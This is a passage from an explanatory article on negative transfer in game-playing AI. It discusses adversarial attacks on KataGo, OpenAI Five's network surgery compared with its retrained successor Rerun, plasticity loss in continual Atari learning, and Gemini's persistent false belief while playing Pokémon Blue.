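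Wang and colleagues found that a corrected network took more computing to exploit than an uncorrected one, and thought that much more training on ring positions might also make attacks require too much computing to be practical. The results up to May 2024 are not encouraging. That month's network had received 4.7 times as much training with ring positions as the one from May 2023, yet adapting an existing adversary to beat it took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's whole training.

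Ordinary self-play is even less promising as a remedy. Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison at many stages of training. Both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger.

An adversary's failure to beat a network that uses deep search doesn't prove that the network is safe, because progress in training an adversary is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

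### Where matters stand

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, and there appears to be no published test of a newly trained adversary against a network from 2025 or 2026. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) came out in May. The program has also reportedly added support for transformers this year, but Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that a transformer alone would remove the error.

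"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" suggests that training KataGo against a large enough variety of attacks might protect it, because defending against any one attack takes little compute. That would require faster ways to find attacks. The paper also suggests training against a population of different strategies instead of copies of one player, or letting KataGo keep learning while an adversary searches for weaknesses. The adversaries in all these experiments had the advantage of practising against an opponent that could not adapt.

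## Dota 2: carrying one agent through rule changes or training it afresh

Unlike Go, whose rules stayed the same while KataGo's developers tried to correct the program, Dota 2 kept changing while OpenAI trained an agent to play it. At the end, OpenAI also trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game.

Dota 2 is a computer game for two teams of five. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the opposing base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, mainly against itself. It used 17 of the game's 117 heroes. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although in 3,140 of its wins the human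 team abandoned the game.

During those ten months the game's publisher, Valve, released new versions with different items, abilities and maps, and OpenAI Five had to play the current version to compete against human teams. The agent last switched versions eight days before its match with OG. The researchers also let it use more of the game's items and actions over time, and they changed its network and training. Starting again after each change was impractical, so they carried the trained network across the changes using methods they called surgery. They count more than twenty successful surgeries, though their dated list has 15 entries, several of which combine more than one change.

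### Enlarging a network without changing its play

The aim of surgery was that the new network should start out playing exactly as the old one did:

π_new(E_new(s)) = π_old(E_old(s)) for every game state s.

Here E turns the state of the game into the numbers the network receives, and π turns those numbers into a probability for each action. The new network may receive more numbers than the old one, but it must choose actions with the same probabilities.

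Suppose one unit in a network computes y = 2x and the next layer computes z = 3y, so an input of 5 gives 30. The researchers added new units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. If a new unit's incoming weight is 0.7, its activity is 3.5 and the output is still 3 × 10 + 0 × 3.5 = 30. Training can then change the zero weight, because the change depends on the unit's activity, which isn't zero. If both weights started at zero, training would change neither, and the unit would never affect the output.

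The researchers added new inputs in a similar way. When they introduced timers for map events, they set the timers' initial weights to zero, so the agent ignored the timers at first and learned to use them only if they helped.

The network's memory was harder to enlarge. In August 2018 the researchers doubled it from 2,048 units to 4,096, which increased the network from about 44 million weights to 157 million. Memory units feed back into one another, so random new weights would have disturbed the old units. Setting the new weights to zero would have left all the new units permanently identical. The researchers used small random weights, making them as large as they could without noticeably lowering the agent's rating.

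Removing parts of the network was mostly impossible, because a smaller network generally can't reproduce the old one exactly. Obsolete inputs therefore stayed, fixed at constant values.

Reusing an agent also requires working out where its old weights belong in the new network. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated this in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* by tracing which inputs reach which weights before and after a change. When they added 12 inputs for each hero, their program could carry over 98.68% of the weights. They left open how to continue training afterwards without disrupting the transferred weights.

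### Phasing in new rules

Surgery guarantees that the agent plays the same way immediately after the change, which doesn't help if the new rules require different play. This was seldom a serious problem with new versions of Dota 2, because the old agent usually played well enough under the new rules to adapt smoothly.

New actions caused more trouble. Buyback lets a player whose hero has died pay to bring it back at once. At first, a hand-written script decided when OpenAI Five used it. When the researchers switched that decision to the network in every game at once, the network used buyback worse than the script had. The agent then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped.

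The researchers therefore introduced such changes gradually, raising the share of training games played under the new rule from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly. They also set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours after a surgery, so that the statistics used to scale each weight's corrections could settle before any weight changed.

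The small share of unusual levels in CoinRun was meant to break a shortcut, whereas the small share of games with changed rules in Dota 2 protected a strategy that mostly still worked. But it would protect a bad habit too, because a habit that fails in only a few games reduces the agent's reward only slightly.

OpenAI avoided the problem in one case. Its final agent did not play the hero Lich because version 7.20 had changed his abilities significantly, according to OpenAI's announcement of the OG match.

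### The agent that started again

After retiring OpenAI Five, the researchers trained a new agent, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final game version, network design and code.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 10 months | about 2 months |
| Computing, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 by the OG match, 820 ± 50 in all | 150 ± 5 |
| Games won against the other | under 2% | over 98% |

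A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second. These figures include only the computation that adjusted the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost of training. The paper's main text gives 12 June 2019 as the date Rerun ended, but an appendix gives 12 July. The later date must be right, because training began on 18 May and the researchers were still changing its settings 42 days later.

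Rerun beat OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the computing, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped training it. It had trained by self-play rather than against OpenAI Five, so it had not learned to exploit one particular opponent's weaknesses, as the Go adversaries had. Berner and colleagues conclude that the agent carried through surgery "ultimately plateaued at a weaker skill level" than a fresh one could reach.

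That looks like negative transfer on a very large scale. But the two agents differed in more than their starting weights.

### Old habits or better settings?

OpenAI Five may have been held back by habits from earlier versions and earlier stages of training. The researchers had seen one such habit form around Roshan, a powerful creature that waits at a fixed place on the map. Early in training the agents could not beat Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near it. The researchers therefore varied Roshan's health between games so that it was sometimes easy to kill.

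The researchers also found that a remnant of an abandoned experiment was measurably hurting the agent. They had briefly varied how much of each hero's reward went to the whole team, and had given the network an input that identified the current setting. They dropped the idea but couldn't remove the input, which left 128 learned numbers that no longer depended on anything in the game. When one of the researchers replaced these numbers with zeros, the agent won about 55% of its games, presumably against the unaltered version. The researchers suspect that training had missed this improvement because it barely affected the agent's reward, which included points for things like gold and kills as well as for winning. Like the corridor agent that kept going right, OpenAI Five had little error to learn from. However, this improvement explains very little of a 98% win rate.

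The other reading is that Rerun benefited from settled code and hyperparameters (the settings that designers choose for training, such as the learning rate), which the team had worked out while training OpenAI Five. Before a tournament in August 2018, the team repeatedly changed OpenAI Five's learning rate under time pressure, and later judged this a poor way to choose it. At times OpenAI Five also trained on each piece of game data 2.7 times on average, and in small trials, reusing data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Rerun used each piece about once, and the researchers changed only four of its hyperparameters, on a schedule based on what they had learned from OpenAI Five.

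Rerun also had more practice under the final rules. OpenAI Five switched to version 7.21 on 5 April 2019 and stopped training 17 days later, whereas Rerun played that version for all 55 days of its training.

Being introduced to the game gradually may even have helped OpenAI Five. Divine Rapier is an item that drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can then pick it up. When the researchers tried to train a new agent with every item available from the start, it began using the Rapier and its rating fell. With the item banned, the rating kept rising. OpenAI Five first encountered the Rapier after five months, when its heroes already shared all their rewards. The researchers suspect that with less sharing, the item made each hero's reward too erratic to predict.

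The comparison therefore can't show how much failing to unlearn hurt OpenAI Five. There is evidence of particular bad habits, but their measured effect is small, and nobody measured how much the better settings helped.

### Runs that would separate the explanations

A fair test would train two new agents with Rerun's code, hyperparameters and total computing. One would play only the final version, while the other would go through the old sequence of versions, items and actions, with surgery at each change. Since everything else would be equal, a consistent gap would be due to that history. The researchers would need several runs of each, because even in their small trials, identical runs differed by about 2 points on a rating scale where 8.3 points correspond to an 80% win rate. Each full-size run would need about as much computing as Rerun did.

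A test that needs less compute would be to continue training OpenAI Five's final network with Rerun's settings for another 150 petaflop/s-days. If the network caught up with Rerun, its old habits would not be a lasting handicap. If it didn't, the cause could be those habits or a loss of plasticity.

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, offer a way to test for lost plasticity. They freeze the later layers of a trained network, written h below, and add two identical copies with fresh random weights:

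output = h_old(x) + h_new(x) − h_copy(x).

From then on, only h_new and the network's earlier layers train. At first h_new and h_copy cancel out, so the agent plays as before but has fresh weights to learn with. In the Atari game Phoenix, this doubled the final score of an agent that had stopped improving. In Assault it made no difference, because the agent had reached a stage that required an action it had never needed before. OpenAI Five would resemble the Phoenix agent if new weights restarted its progress, and the Assault agent if it kept avoiding something useful.

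Another option is to train a fresh network to imitate the old one and then continue training it. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes this method for a different purpose. The new network would inherit OpenAI Five's habits but not its weights, so if it stalled at the same level, the habits would be a more likely cause than the old weights.

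### What continuing saved

Rerun took about two months, so Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They call this comparison naive and say they would probably have made fewer changes. But Rerun was fast partly because of lessons from the longer run, which would not have been available for restarts in 2018. Twenty Reruns would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, nearly four times as much as OpenAI Five.

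Continuing to train the same agent also meant that the researchers always had a strong one for testing, which they needed because some features matter only in skilled play.

The savings depend on the game changing faster than a fresh agent can learn it. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the final game is known from the start. In their project, training one agent through the changes and then another from scratch took 970 petaflop/s-days in total, 18% more than training OpenAI Five alone, and the second agent was much stronger.

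### Warm starts since then

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Rerun comparison on a similar scale. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, ran a smaller comparison on ten Atari games. They used an old agent as a temporary teacher for a new network of a different design, a change that surgery can't make. The new agent stayed ahead of one trained from scratch throughout training, and its score after 50 million frames nearly matched the other agent's after 100 million. The teacher's influence has to end, because Agarwal and colleagues found that methods which keep a student close to an imperfect teacher can limit how good it becomes.

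Recent work mostly reports the benefits of starting from a pretrained agent. *NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent trained to imitate 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. The result doesn't show whether a model trained from scratch would overtake the pretrained agent with much longer training.

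Training that starts from a strong agent may also lead to little further progress. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), researchers started new runs of a card-playing agent from the previous champion. Their strongest agent won 51.4% of 2,000 games against the old champion, which doesn't clearly show that it was better.

An agent can lose its head start soon after training resumes. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) reports that small agents taught to copy flawed advice began with high scores, fell almost to zero within a million steps and then recovered. Further training overwrote the copied behaviour before the agents learned to make up for its flaws. OpenAI phased in changes and kept the learning rate at zero for hours to prevent losses of this kind.

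Continued training can also improve an agent's play in a harder version of the same game. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) trained agents for a card game with adjustable difficulty, then trained three of them further at the hardest level. The agent for one character, Defect, went from winning 3.0% of games at that level to 8.1%, after only about 13% more training. The agent for another, Ironclad, improved from 12.4% to 15.6%, but at the easiest level it won 460 of 512 games, down from 479. That loss may be chance, since it was one of twelve such comparisons and only just passed the usual test of significance. Chen and Xie compared these agents with their earlier versions, so the results don't show whether fresh agents trained only at the hardest level would have done better.

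## Atari games in sequence: when earlier games impair the learning of later ones

OpenAI Five stopped improving at a level that Rerun later passed, and the evidence could not show whether the cause was old habits or a network that had become less able to learn. Researchers can study that question with much less compute by training one agent on several Atari games in turn. Three different things can go wrong during this training, and each results in a low score.

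Suppose an agent learns Boxing, then Alien, and then returns to Boxing.

- It may have forgotten Boxing. Its first rounds back are poor, but with practice it improves at least as fast as a beginner.
- It may have lost plasticity. It now learns slowly or not at all, and would do so in any other game as well.
- It may have brought a misleading lesson from Alien. The harm then depends on what Alien taught it, and the same amount of practice at another game might have done no harm.

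The second and third problems both cause negative transfer, because a fresh agent would end up with a better score, but forgetting alone does not. *CORA* (2021), a set of benchmarks that includes Atari, Procgen and the dungeon game NetHack, therefore measures forgetting separately from how well an agent plays a new game before training on it. Neither measurement shows how well the agent can still learn. Testing that requires training the agent on the new game and comparing it with a fresh one.

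### Five games in a loop

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* with Rainbow, an agent that combines several refinements of DQN. Rainbow played each game for 20 million frames, or nearly four days at normal speed, before moving to the next. After five games it returned to the first, so 80 million frames of other games separated successive visits to the same game. The researchers never reset its weights or cleared its replay buffer, a store of the latest million frames from which the agent keeps learning.

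Rainbow played relatively well on its first visit to each game. On later visits to most of the games, it learned more slowly and finished with a lower score, and in some cases it eventually stopped improving. The same decline appeared with ten games, with longer and shorter visits, and with the original DQN.

Abbas and colleagues compared Rainbow with an agent that starts from scratch at every switch, but they did not run that agent. They took a new Rainbow's scores from its first visit to a game and repeated them for every later visit, which is reasonable because a fresh agent should do equally well each time on average. Each of Rainbow's curves averages only five runs because some experiments took 50 days. The researchers say their results demonstrate that such agents can fail in this way but don't prove that they always will.

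Switching between modes of a single game did less damage. Rainbow's performance declined as it cycled through ten modes of Breakout, especially in modes that change how the ball behaves, such as those that let the player catch or steer it. But in Freeway it recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and exceeded its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders its performance held steady in all modes but one. So a long series of changes is not enough on its own to impair learning. The kind of change also matters, though Abbas and colleagues found it hard to predict which changes would be harmful.

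### Errors that no longer reach the weights

Rainbow's network consists largely of units called ReLUs. Such a unit passes on its input x if x is positive and otherwise outputs zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

When training corrects the weights leading into a unit, it multiplies the error by several factors, one of which is 0 whenever the unit outputs 0. A unit that outputs 0 on every screen the agent sees therefore receives no correction, however large the error.

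Abbas and colleagues found that this had happened to most of Rainbow's later layers. By the tenth visit to Alien, its weights were changing only 20% as much as on the first visit, although its errors had grown. In an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames, the weights were changing 75% as much, and the errors had shrunk. In the agent that cycled through games, the share of active units fell below 1%, or about five in a layer of 512. The earlier layers, which process the image, stayed active, but corrections have to pass through the inactive later layers to reach them.

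The corridor agent stopped learning about "go right" because it made no error. Rainbow made large errors that hardly changed its weights.

The remedy that Abbas and colleagues tried replaces each ReLU with a pair:

CReLU(x) = [max(0, x), max(0, −x)].

An input of 3 gives 3 and 0, and an input of −3 gives 0 and 3. One of the two outputs is active unless the input is zero, so about half of all outputs stay active throughout training. With this change, Rainbow maintained or improved its performance on successive visits to all five games, and did at least as well as the imagined agent that starts from scratch.

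Two checks make it more likely that the active units were responsible. CReLU doubles the number of outputs, which normally adds weights to the next layer, but a version with fewer weights than the original network also kept its ability to learn. CReLU also gave no general advantage, since both kinds of network reached similar scores when they learned a single game from scratch.

The agent with CReLU still forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it when it returned. With each visit it fell further behind an agent that had practised the same game without interruption, except in Atlantis and Boxing, where one visit was enough to reach a good score. Restoring plasticity let Rainbow learn like a new agent, but it benefited little from the hundreds of millions of frames it had already played.

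The agent with CReLU did not finish below a fresh one, which suggests that habits from the other four games did no lasting harm in this experiment. Either those habits were harmless, or the agent unlearned them within 20 million frames once its network could change again.

### Early experience and periodic resets

Early experience can also impair later learning within a single game. Early in training, an agent has little data, most of it from bad play, and it may fit this data so closely that it cannot adjust to better data later. Evgenii Nikishin and others called this the primacy bias in 2022. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the primacy bias and Rainbow's decline have the same underlying cause, but they leave the connection for later work.

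The usual correction is to reset some or all of the network's weights to random values at intervals, while keeping the replay buffer. After a full reset the agent plays like a beginner, but it can relearn quickly because its network learns as readily as a new one and the buffer holds a large amount of experience, much of it from better play than a beginner could produce. *Reset & Distill* cites three studies in which resets helped agents learn a single task, including a broad comparison in which resets worked better than various forms of regularisation.

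Resetting only works while the buffer still holds the data the agent needs to relearn. In the five-game loop, a buffer of one million frames contains only the new game after a twentieth of a visit. A full reset at the next switch would erase the weights for the earlier games, and the buffer would no longer hold the data to relearn them. This wouldn't matter for Rainbow, which forgot those games anyway, but it would for an agent expected to keep playing them.

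A partial reset discards less of what the network has learned. ReDo, for example, resets only units that have become inactive. This helps when inactive units are the problem, but it does not remove a misleading lesson stored in active units.

### AFEC: forgetting on purpose

Most methods for learning a series of tasks try to prevent forgetting, which is a mistake if knowledge of old tasks interferes with learning a new one. In *AFEC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured this interference in Atari games. They trained PPO agents on eight games, including Boxing, Gopher and Star Gunner, in three different orders, and scaled the rewards so that the best result of plain fine-tuning in each game counted as 1. Networks that learned each game from random weights averaged 2.16, 1.44 and 1.68 for the three orders. Agents that started from weights trained on earlier games therefore scored 53.67%,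 30.66% and 40.56% lower than fresh networks.

The researchers suggest that the best ways of playing these games may differ too much, in which case what the agent learned in earlier games would mislead it in later ones. But they did not check for silent units or other signs of lost plasticity, so their results establish negative transfer but not its cause. The rewards also varied greatly between runs, so part of the difference between the three orders may be due to chance.

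Their correction builds on elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method against forgetting, and adds one term to it. The agent is trained to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)² + (λₑ/2) Σ Gᵢ (θᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is one weight of the network, and each sum runs over all the weights.

1. L(θ) is the ordinary training loss on the new game. On its own, it amounts to plain fine-tuning.
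2. The second term holds each weight near aᵢ, its value after the old games. Fᵢ measures how important the weight was there, which means how strongly a small change in it would alter the network's output. The first two terms together are EWC.
3. The third term pulls each weight towards bᵢ, its value in a temporary set of weights that learned only the new game. Gᵢ measures its importance in that set.

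Training on a new game has two stages. The temporary weights first learn the game without any penalty for departing from the old games. The main network then learns it with all three terms. Afterward, the program discards the temporary weights, so the agent doesn't grow.

An example with one weight shows how the third term weakens old knowledge. Suppose the old games left the weight at 2 and the temporary weights put it at −1. If we ignore L(θ), the loss is smallest at the average of these values, weighted by λF and λₑG. If the weight mattered a lot in the old games (λF = 9) and little in the new one (λₑG = 1), the result is (9 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 10 = 1.7, close to its old value. If it mattered little before (λF = 1) and more now (λₑG = 3), the result is (1 × 2 − 3 × 1) / 4 = −0.25, and the weight loses most of what it stored from the old games. EWC alone would pull the weight back towards 2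 in both cases.

Wang and colleagues derive this term from a forgetting factor β between 0 and 1. They describe what the agent knows as a probability distribution over possible weights, and mix the distribution after the old games with the one from before any training:

p_mixed(θ) ∝ p(θ | old games)^(1−β) × p(θ)^β

With β = 0 the agent keeps everything it has learned, and with β = 1 it starts from scratch. The multiplier λₑ is proportional to β/(1 − β), which is 0.25 for β = 0.2, 1 for β = 0.5 and 9 for β = 0.9. The researchers tried several values of β because nobody can calculate the best one directly.

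AFEC raised the best reward on each new game by an average of 35.28%, 50.55% and 28.00% over EWC in the three orders. Adding the third term to memory aware synapses, which measures importance differently, gave gains of 30.09%, 61.12% and 26.63%. AFEC also did better on the total over all games learned so far, so losses on other games did not outweigh these gains. In separate image-recognition tests, AFEC and EWC led to similar amounts of forgetting.

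These gains are over other methods that protect old knowledge, and a fresh network is a harder baseline to match. In the first game order, a fresh network scored 2.16 times as much as plain fine-tuning. AFEC's 35.28% gain over EWC would match that only if EWC learned new games about 60% better than plain fine-tuning did, which is unlikely because EWC restricts how far the weights can move. AFEC therefore probably recovered only part of the performance lost to earlier games, at least in that order.

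### Does it matter which task came first?

*Reset & Distill* tries to separate the effects of lost plasticity from those of misleading earlier learning. Its main experiments use Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, and the 2024 version lists the lack of Atari experiments as a limitation. The 2025 version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues), adds Atari results, but the central evidence still comes from the robot arm.

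The researchers chose 24 tasks that an agent can learn almost perfectly from scratch in 3 million steps. They then trained agents on two tasks in a row, with plain fine-tuning, and compared their success on the second task with that of an agent that learned it from scratch. They ran each of 39 task pairings ten times with each of two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), for a total of 780 runs.

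How much an earlier task impaired learning of a later one depended on the pair. With SAC, plate-sliding tasks rarely impaired later tasks or were impaired by earlier ones. Pushing tasks did little to impair later tasks but were often impaired when they came second. Sweeping tasks both impaired later tasks and were impaired by earlier ones. Impairment was generally worse with PPO than with SAC. Differences in exploration may explain this, though the study did not test it. SAC gives agents a bonus for varying their actions, which these PPO agents did not receive. An agent that seldom departs from its old habits may never find the new reward, like the corridor agent that never tried the coin.

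An agent learned to sweep an object into a hole, then to push one past a wall, then to close a window. Both algorithms could learn the pushing task from scratch, but they failed at it completely after the sweeping task. In separate runs, the researchers added four remedies for lost plasticity, including CReLU and ReDo, but success remained far below that of an agent trained from scratch. Standard signs of lost plasticity also conflicted. For instance, many units had become inactive, but the weights were still changing a good deal.

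*Reset & Distill* concludes that the content of the earlier task matters and that lost plasticity cannot explain the whole problem. The dependence on the first task is weak evidence for this, since Abbas and colleagues found that lost plasticity also varied with the kind of change. Stronger evidence is that the agents that failed at pushing later did much better at closing the window, which should not have happened if their networks had simply become unable to learn.

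The other result comes from a test of Progress & Compress, an older method in which one network learns the new task while a second stores earlier skills. A connection called an adaptor lets the learner use the second network's features. The researchers ran the method with and without a reset of the learner, and with and without the adaptor. Without a reset, the learner failed at the pushing task. With a reset and the adaptor, it still struggled. It succeeded only with a reset and no adaptor. Lost plasticity in the learner can't explain why it struggled after a reset, because all its weights were new. But this was a single series of tasks, learned only with SAC, and the old features may have been useless rather than misleading.

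These results don't necessarily contradict those with Rainbow. CReLU worked for Rainbow, which estimates action values and trained for 20 million frames on each Atari game, but failed for actor-critic agents that trained for 3 million steps on each robot task. Old weights can cause both problems, and which one dominates may depend on the algorithm, the tasks and the time available for relearning.

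### A fresh learner and a second network that remembers

The method that gives *Reset & Distill* its name divides the work between two networks. A learner, with its own actor and critic, begins each task from random weights. A second network never practises any task itself and only copies what successive learners have mastered. Each task has five steps:

1. Reset all the learner's weights.
2. Train the learner on the new task by ordinary reinforcement learning.
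3. Record a large number of situations from its play, with the probabilities it gives to its actions.
4. Train the second network to reproduce these probabilities, and at the same time those in smaller samples saved from earlier tasks.
5. Save a small sample of the new records for the next time.

The loss for step 4 has two parts:

loss = Σ_new KL(learner ‖ copy) + Σ_old KL(copy ‖ earlier learner)

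KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. If the learner moves left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, while the copy gives each move 0.5, then KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The first sum trains the copy on the new task, and the second penalises it for drifting away from the old ones. The main experiments used a saved sample of 10,000 situations per task, and cutting it to 1,000 made no noticeable difference.

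The researchers tested the method on series of eight tasks. The table covers the hard series, which they built from pairings already known to cause harm. Each cell lists the figure for SAC first and PPO second, in percentage points of success.

| Method | New tasks, compared with a beginner | Forgetting of old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −50.0 / −62.4 | 50.4 / 33.1 |
| EWC | −45.7 / −67.6 | 51.2 / 28.1 |
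| Cloning old behaviour | −51.3 / −60.8 | 0.5 / 4.3 |
| Cloning, with CReLU | −55.8 / −61.0 | 6.7 / 0.3 |
| Reset & Distill | −4.1 / +2.5 | 0.8 / 2.9 |

The third row separates forgetting from negative transfer especially clearly. Cloning trains a single network on the new task while making it imitate saved samples of its old behaviour. It removed nearly all the forgetting, yet the network learned new tasks as badly as with plain fine-tuning. (PPO's lower forgetting in the first two rows is no advantage, since it had learned fewer tasks that it could forget.)

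The near-zero harm in the last row follows almost directly from the design. The learner starts as a beginner every time, so the figure mainly measures how much skill is lost in copying. The method's real achievement is keeping that loss small. Ahn and colleagues report in the 2025 version that methods designed to increase useful transfer between tasks did not solve the problem either.

### What a reset throws away

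The methods differ mainly in what they give up in order to learn the next game.

| Method | What it discards | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | All weights | The replay buffer, which soon holds only the current game |
| Partial reset | Chosen layers or inactive units | All other weights, including any misleading lessons in them |
| EWC | As little old knowledge as possible | Weights that mattered in old games |
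| AFEC | Old values of weights that the new game needs to change | Weights that mattered mainly in old games |
| CReLU | Nothing deliberately, though new games still overwrite old skills | The ability to learn |
| Reset & Distill | All the learner's weights | A playable copy of every old skill |

Resetting a network also removes useful knowledge. After fine-tuning, the 11×11 Hex network beat a fresh network at Misère Hex. A full reset would have erased everything that gave it this advantage, but resetting only its last layers preserved most of the advantage.

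*Reset & Distill* partly answers this objection. Its second network can still perform the old tasks, so the agent loses no skill it might need again. But the next learner gets no help from that network, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot benefit from useful earlier knowledge. Their tests were unlikely to reveal this drawback, because they chose tasks on which an agent trained from scratch ends up close to perfect, and they measured success at the end of training, so a head start that only saved practice would not count. On their easy series, where old knowledge did little harm, the method performed about as well as cloning.

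One response is to start new learners from the second network when the tasks are related. *On Neural Consolidation for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this some support. It examines networks made by copying several trained networks into one, on tasks with visual input, and reports that they can help with new tasks even before the copying is complete. It also argues that the process filters out networks that would cause negative transfer. The adaptor's failure on the pushing task is a reason for caution, because the stored knowledge impeded a learner that had fresh weights.

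Designers who cannot predict whether earlier games will impair learning could train both a new learner and a fine-tuned one on each game, then keep the better one. This would take up to twice as much computation. Choosing between them after a short trial would take less, but early scores can be misleading, as they were with the Hex networks.

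## Pokémon and altered board games: language models that know another version of the game

The agents in the earlier cases learned their habits from reward in games they had played. A large language model learns mainly by predicting text, and its training data usually includes walkthroughs, rules and forum posts about well-known games. This text shapes the model's prior before its first move, and some of it may describe a different version of the game. People who use such a model over the internet usually can't retrain or reset its weights, so they can only change the text it is given.

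### How a language model plays Pokémon

In Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy game from the 1990s, the player catches creatures, trains them to fight and crosses a map of towns, caves and guarded roads to become champion. A language model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, keeps its notes and turns its moves into button presses.

Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, began streaming games played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. His page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), and an appendix to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describe his harness. On each turn, it takes a screenshot, reads facts such as the player's position from the game's memory, and sends both to the model. The model replies with button presses, which the harness carries out. When Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game, the agent played about as well from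 the text alone.

The model's weights never change during the game, so whatever it learns there has to be kept as text:

- Roughly every 100 turns, a summary replaces the recent messages. Every 1,000 turns, the agent compresses the older summaries further.
- The agent keeps a list of three main goals and several lesser ones, which it can rewrite at any time.
- Every 25 turns, a second copy of the model, called Guidance Gemini, criticises the agent's play and suggests what to do next.

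### The Tea that wasn't in the game

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model several times concluded that it needed the Tea, and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to hand it over.

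The belief in the Tea is an inherited regularity but not a shortcut, because Gemini learned it from text, not from reward. The belief is correct for the remakes, much as the Hex networks' knowledge was correct for ordinary Hex. But self-play in Misère Hex could correct the networks' weights, while Gemini could change only its notes when the guard turned it away.

Gemini solved a problem that can't arise in ordinary play, so the solution can't have come from the training data. On a slope called Cycling Road, it got stuck in a spot that a player can leave only by pressing buttons faster than the harness allowed. After trying other methods for four hours, it escaped by using Fly, a move for travelling between towns.

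The two problems give different feedback. Each method that failed on Cycling Road meant one fewer to try, but a failed search for the Tea leaves open the possibility that it is somewhere else.

### How a false belief survives in the notes

Repeated failure should still count against the belief. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the Tea exists, and each search would have an even chance of finding it if it did. By Bayes' rule, after n failed searches the agent's confidence should be

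0.9 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1).

This gives 82% after one search, 69% after two, 53% after three and 36% after four. The numbers are invented, but an agent that kept count would soon start to consider other explanations. If its summary contains only "Tea not found yet, keep looking", it starts the next hundred turns at 90% again. The corridor agent's learning rule lowers its estimate after each failure, but no such rule applies to a written goal.

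*Gemini 2.5* calls the wider problem "context poisoning". Once misinformation enters the agent's goals and summaries, it can take a very long time to remove, and the agent may pursue impossible goals in the meantime. In one example, the agent planned to walk in and out of a house, hoping a guard elsewhere would move. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on the appendix, singles out the goals list as where a hallucination becomes a fixation.

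The harness's design may explain why such a belief keeps returning. After the agent deletes a false statement from its goals, the statement may survive in a summary, and the agent can copy it back from there. Even if none of the notes contained the false statement, the model's weights would still associate a thirsty guard with Tea. The length of the record may also contribute, because the agent tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans when the text grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), though this evidence is anecdotal, according to Google's report.

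The critic was a weak safeguard because it was the same model reading the same notes. According to Zhang's page, the critic's suggested "walkthrough" came from Gemini's training data and was often wrong or incomplete. Google's report lists the critic as one source of the agent's fixations.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that language models revise beliefs poorly over long games. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, gave three open-weight models games with hidden information, such as an opponent's strategy, and trained simple predictors to read the models' estimates from their internal activity. These estimates gave too much weight to the first and latest observations, and drifted away from Bayes' rule as play went on. In four of the five comparisons, the models' written answers were less accurate than their internal estimates. If larger models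 behave similarly, their notes can lose information that the network had correctly inferred. But none of these games involved a false memory from another version, so the findings don't directly explain the Tea case.

### Telling the model to play as a newcomer

For the second run, Zhang instructed the model to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. According to *Gemini 2.5*, this at least partly worked, since the agent avoided several hallucinations from other games, but it may also have hurt the agent in a few critical places where it could have used correct knowledge. Like a full reset of a network, the instruction applies to good and bad memories alike, but the model still has those memories and may not follow the instruction consistently.

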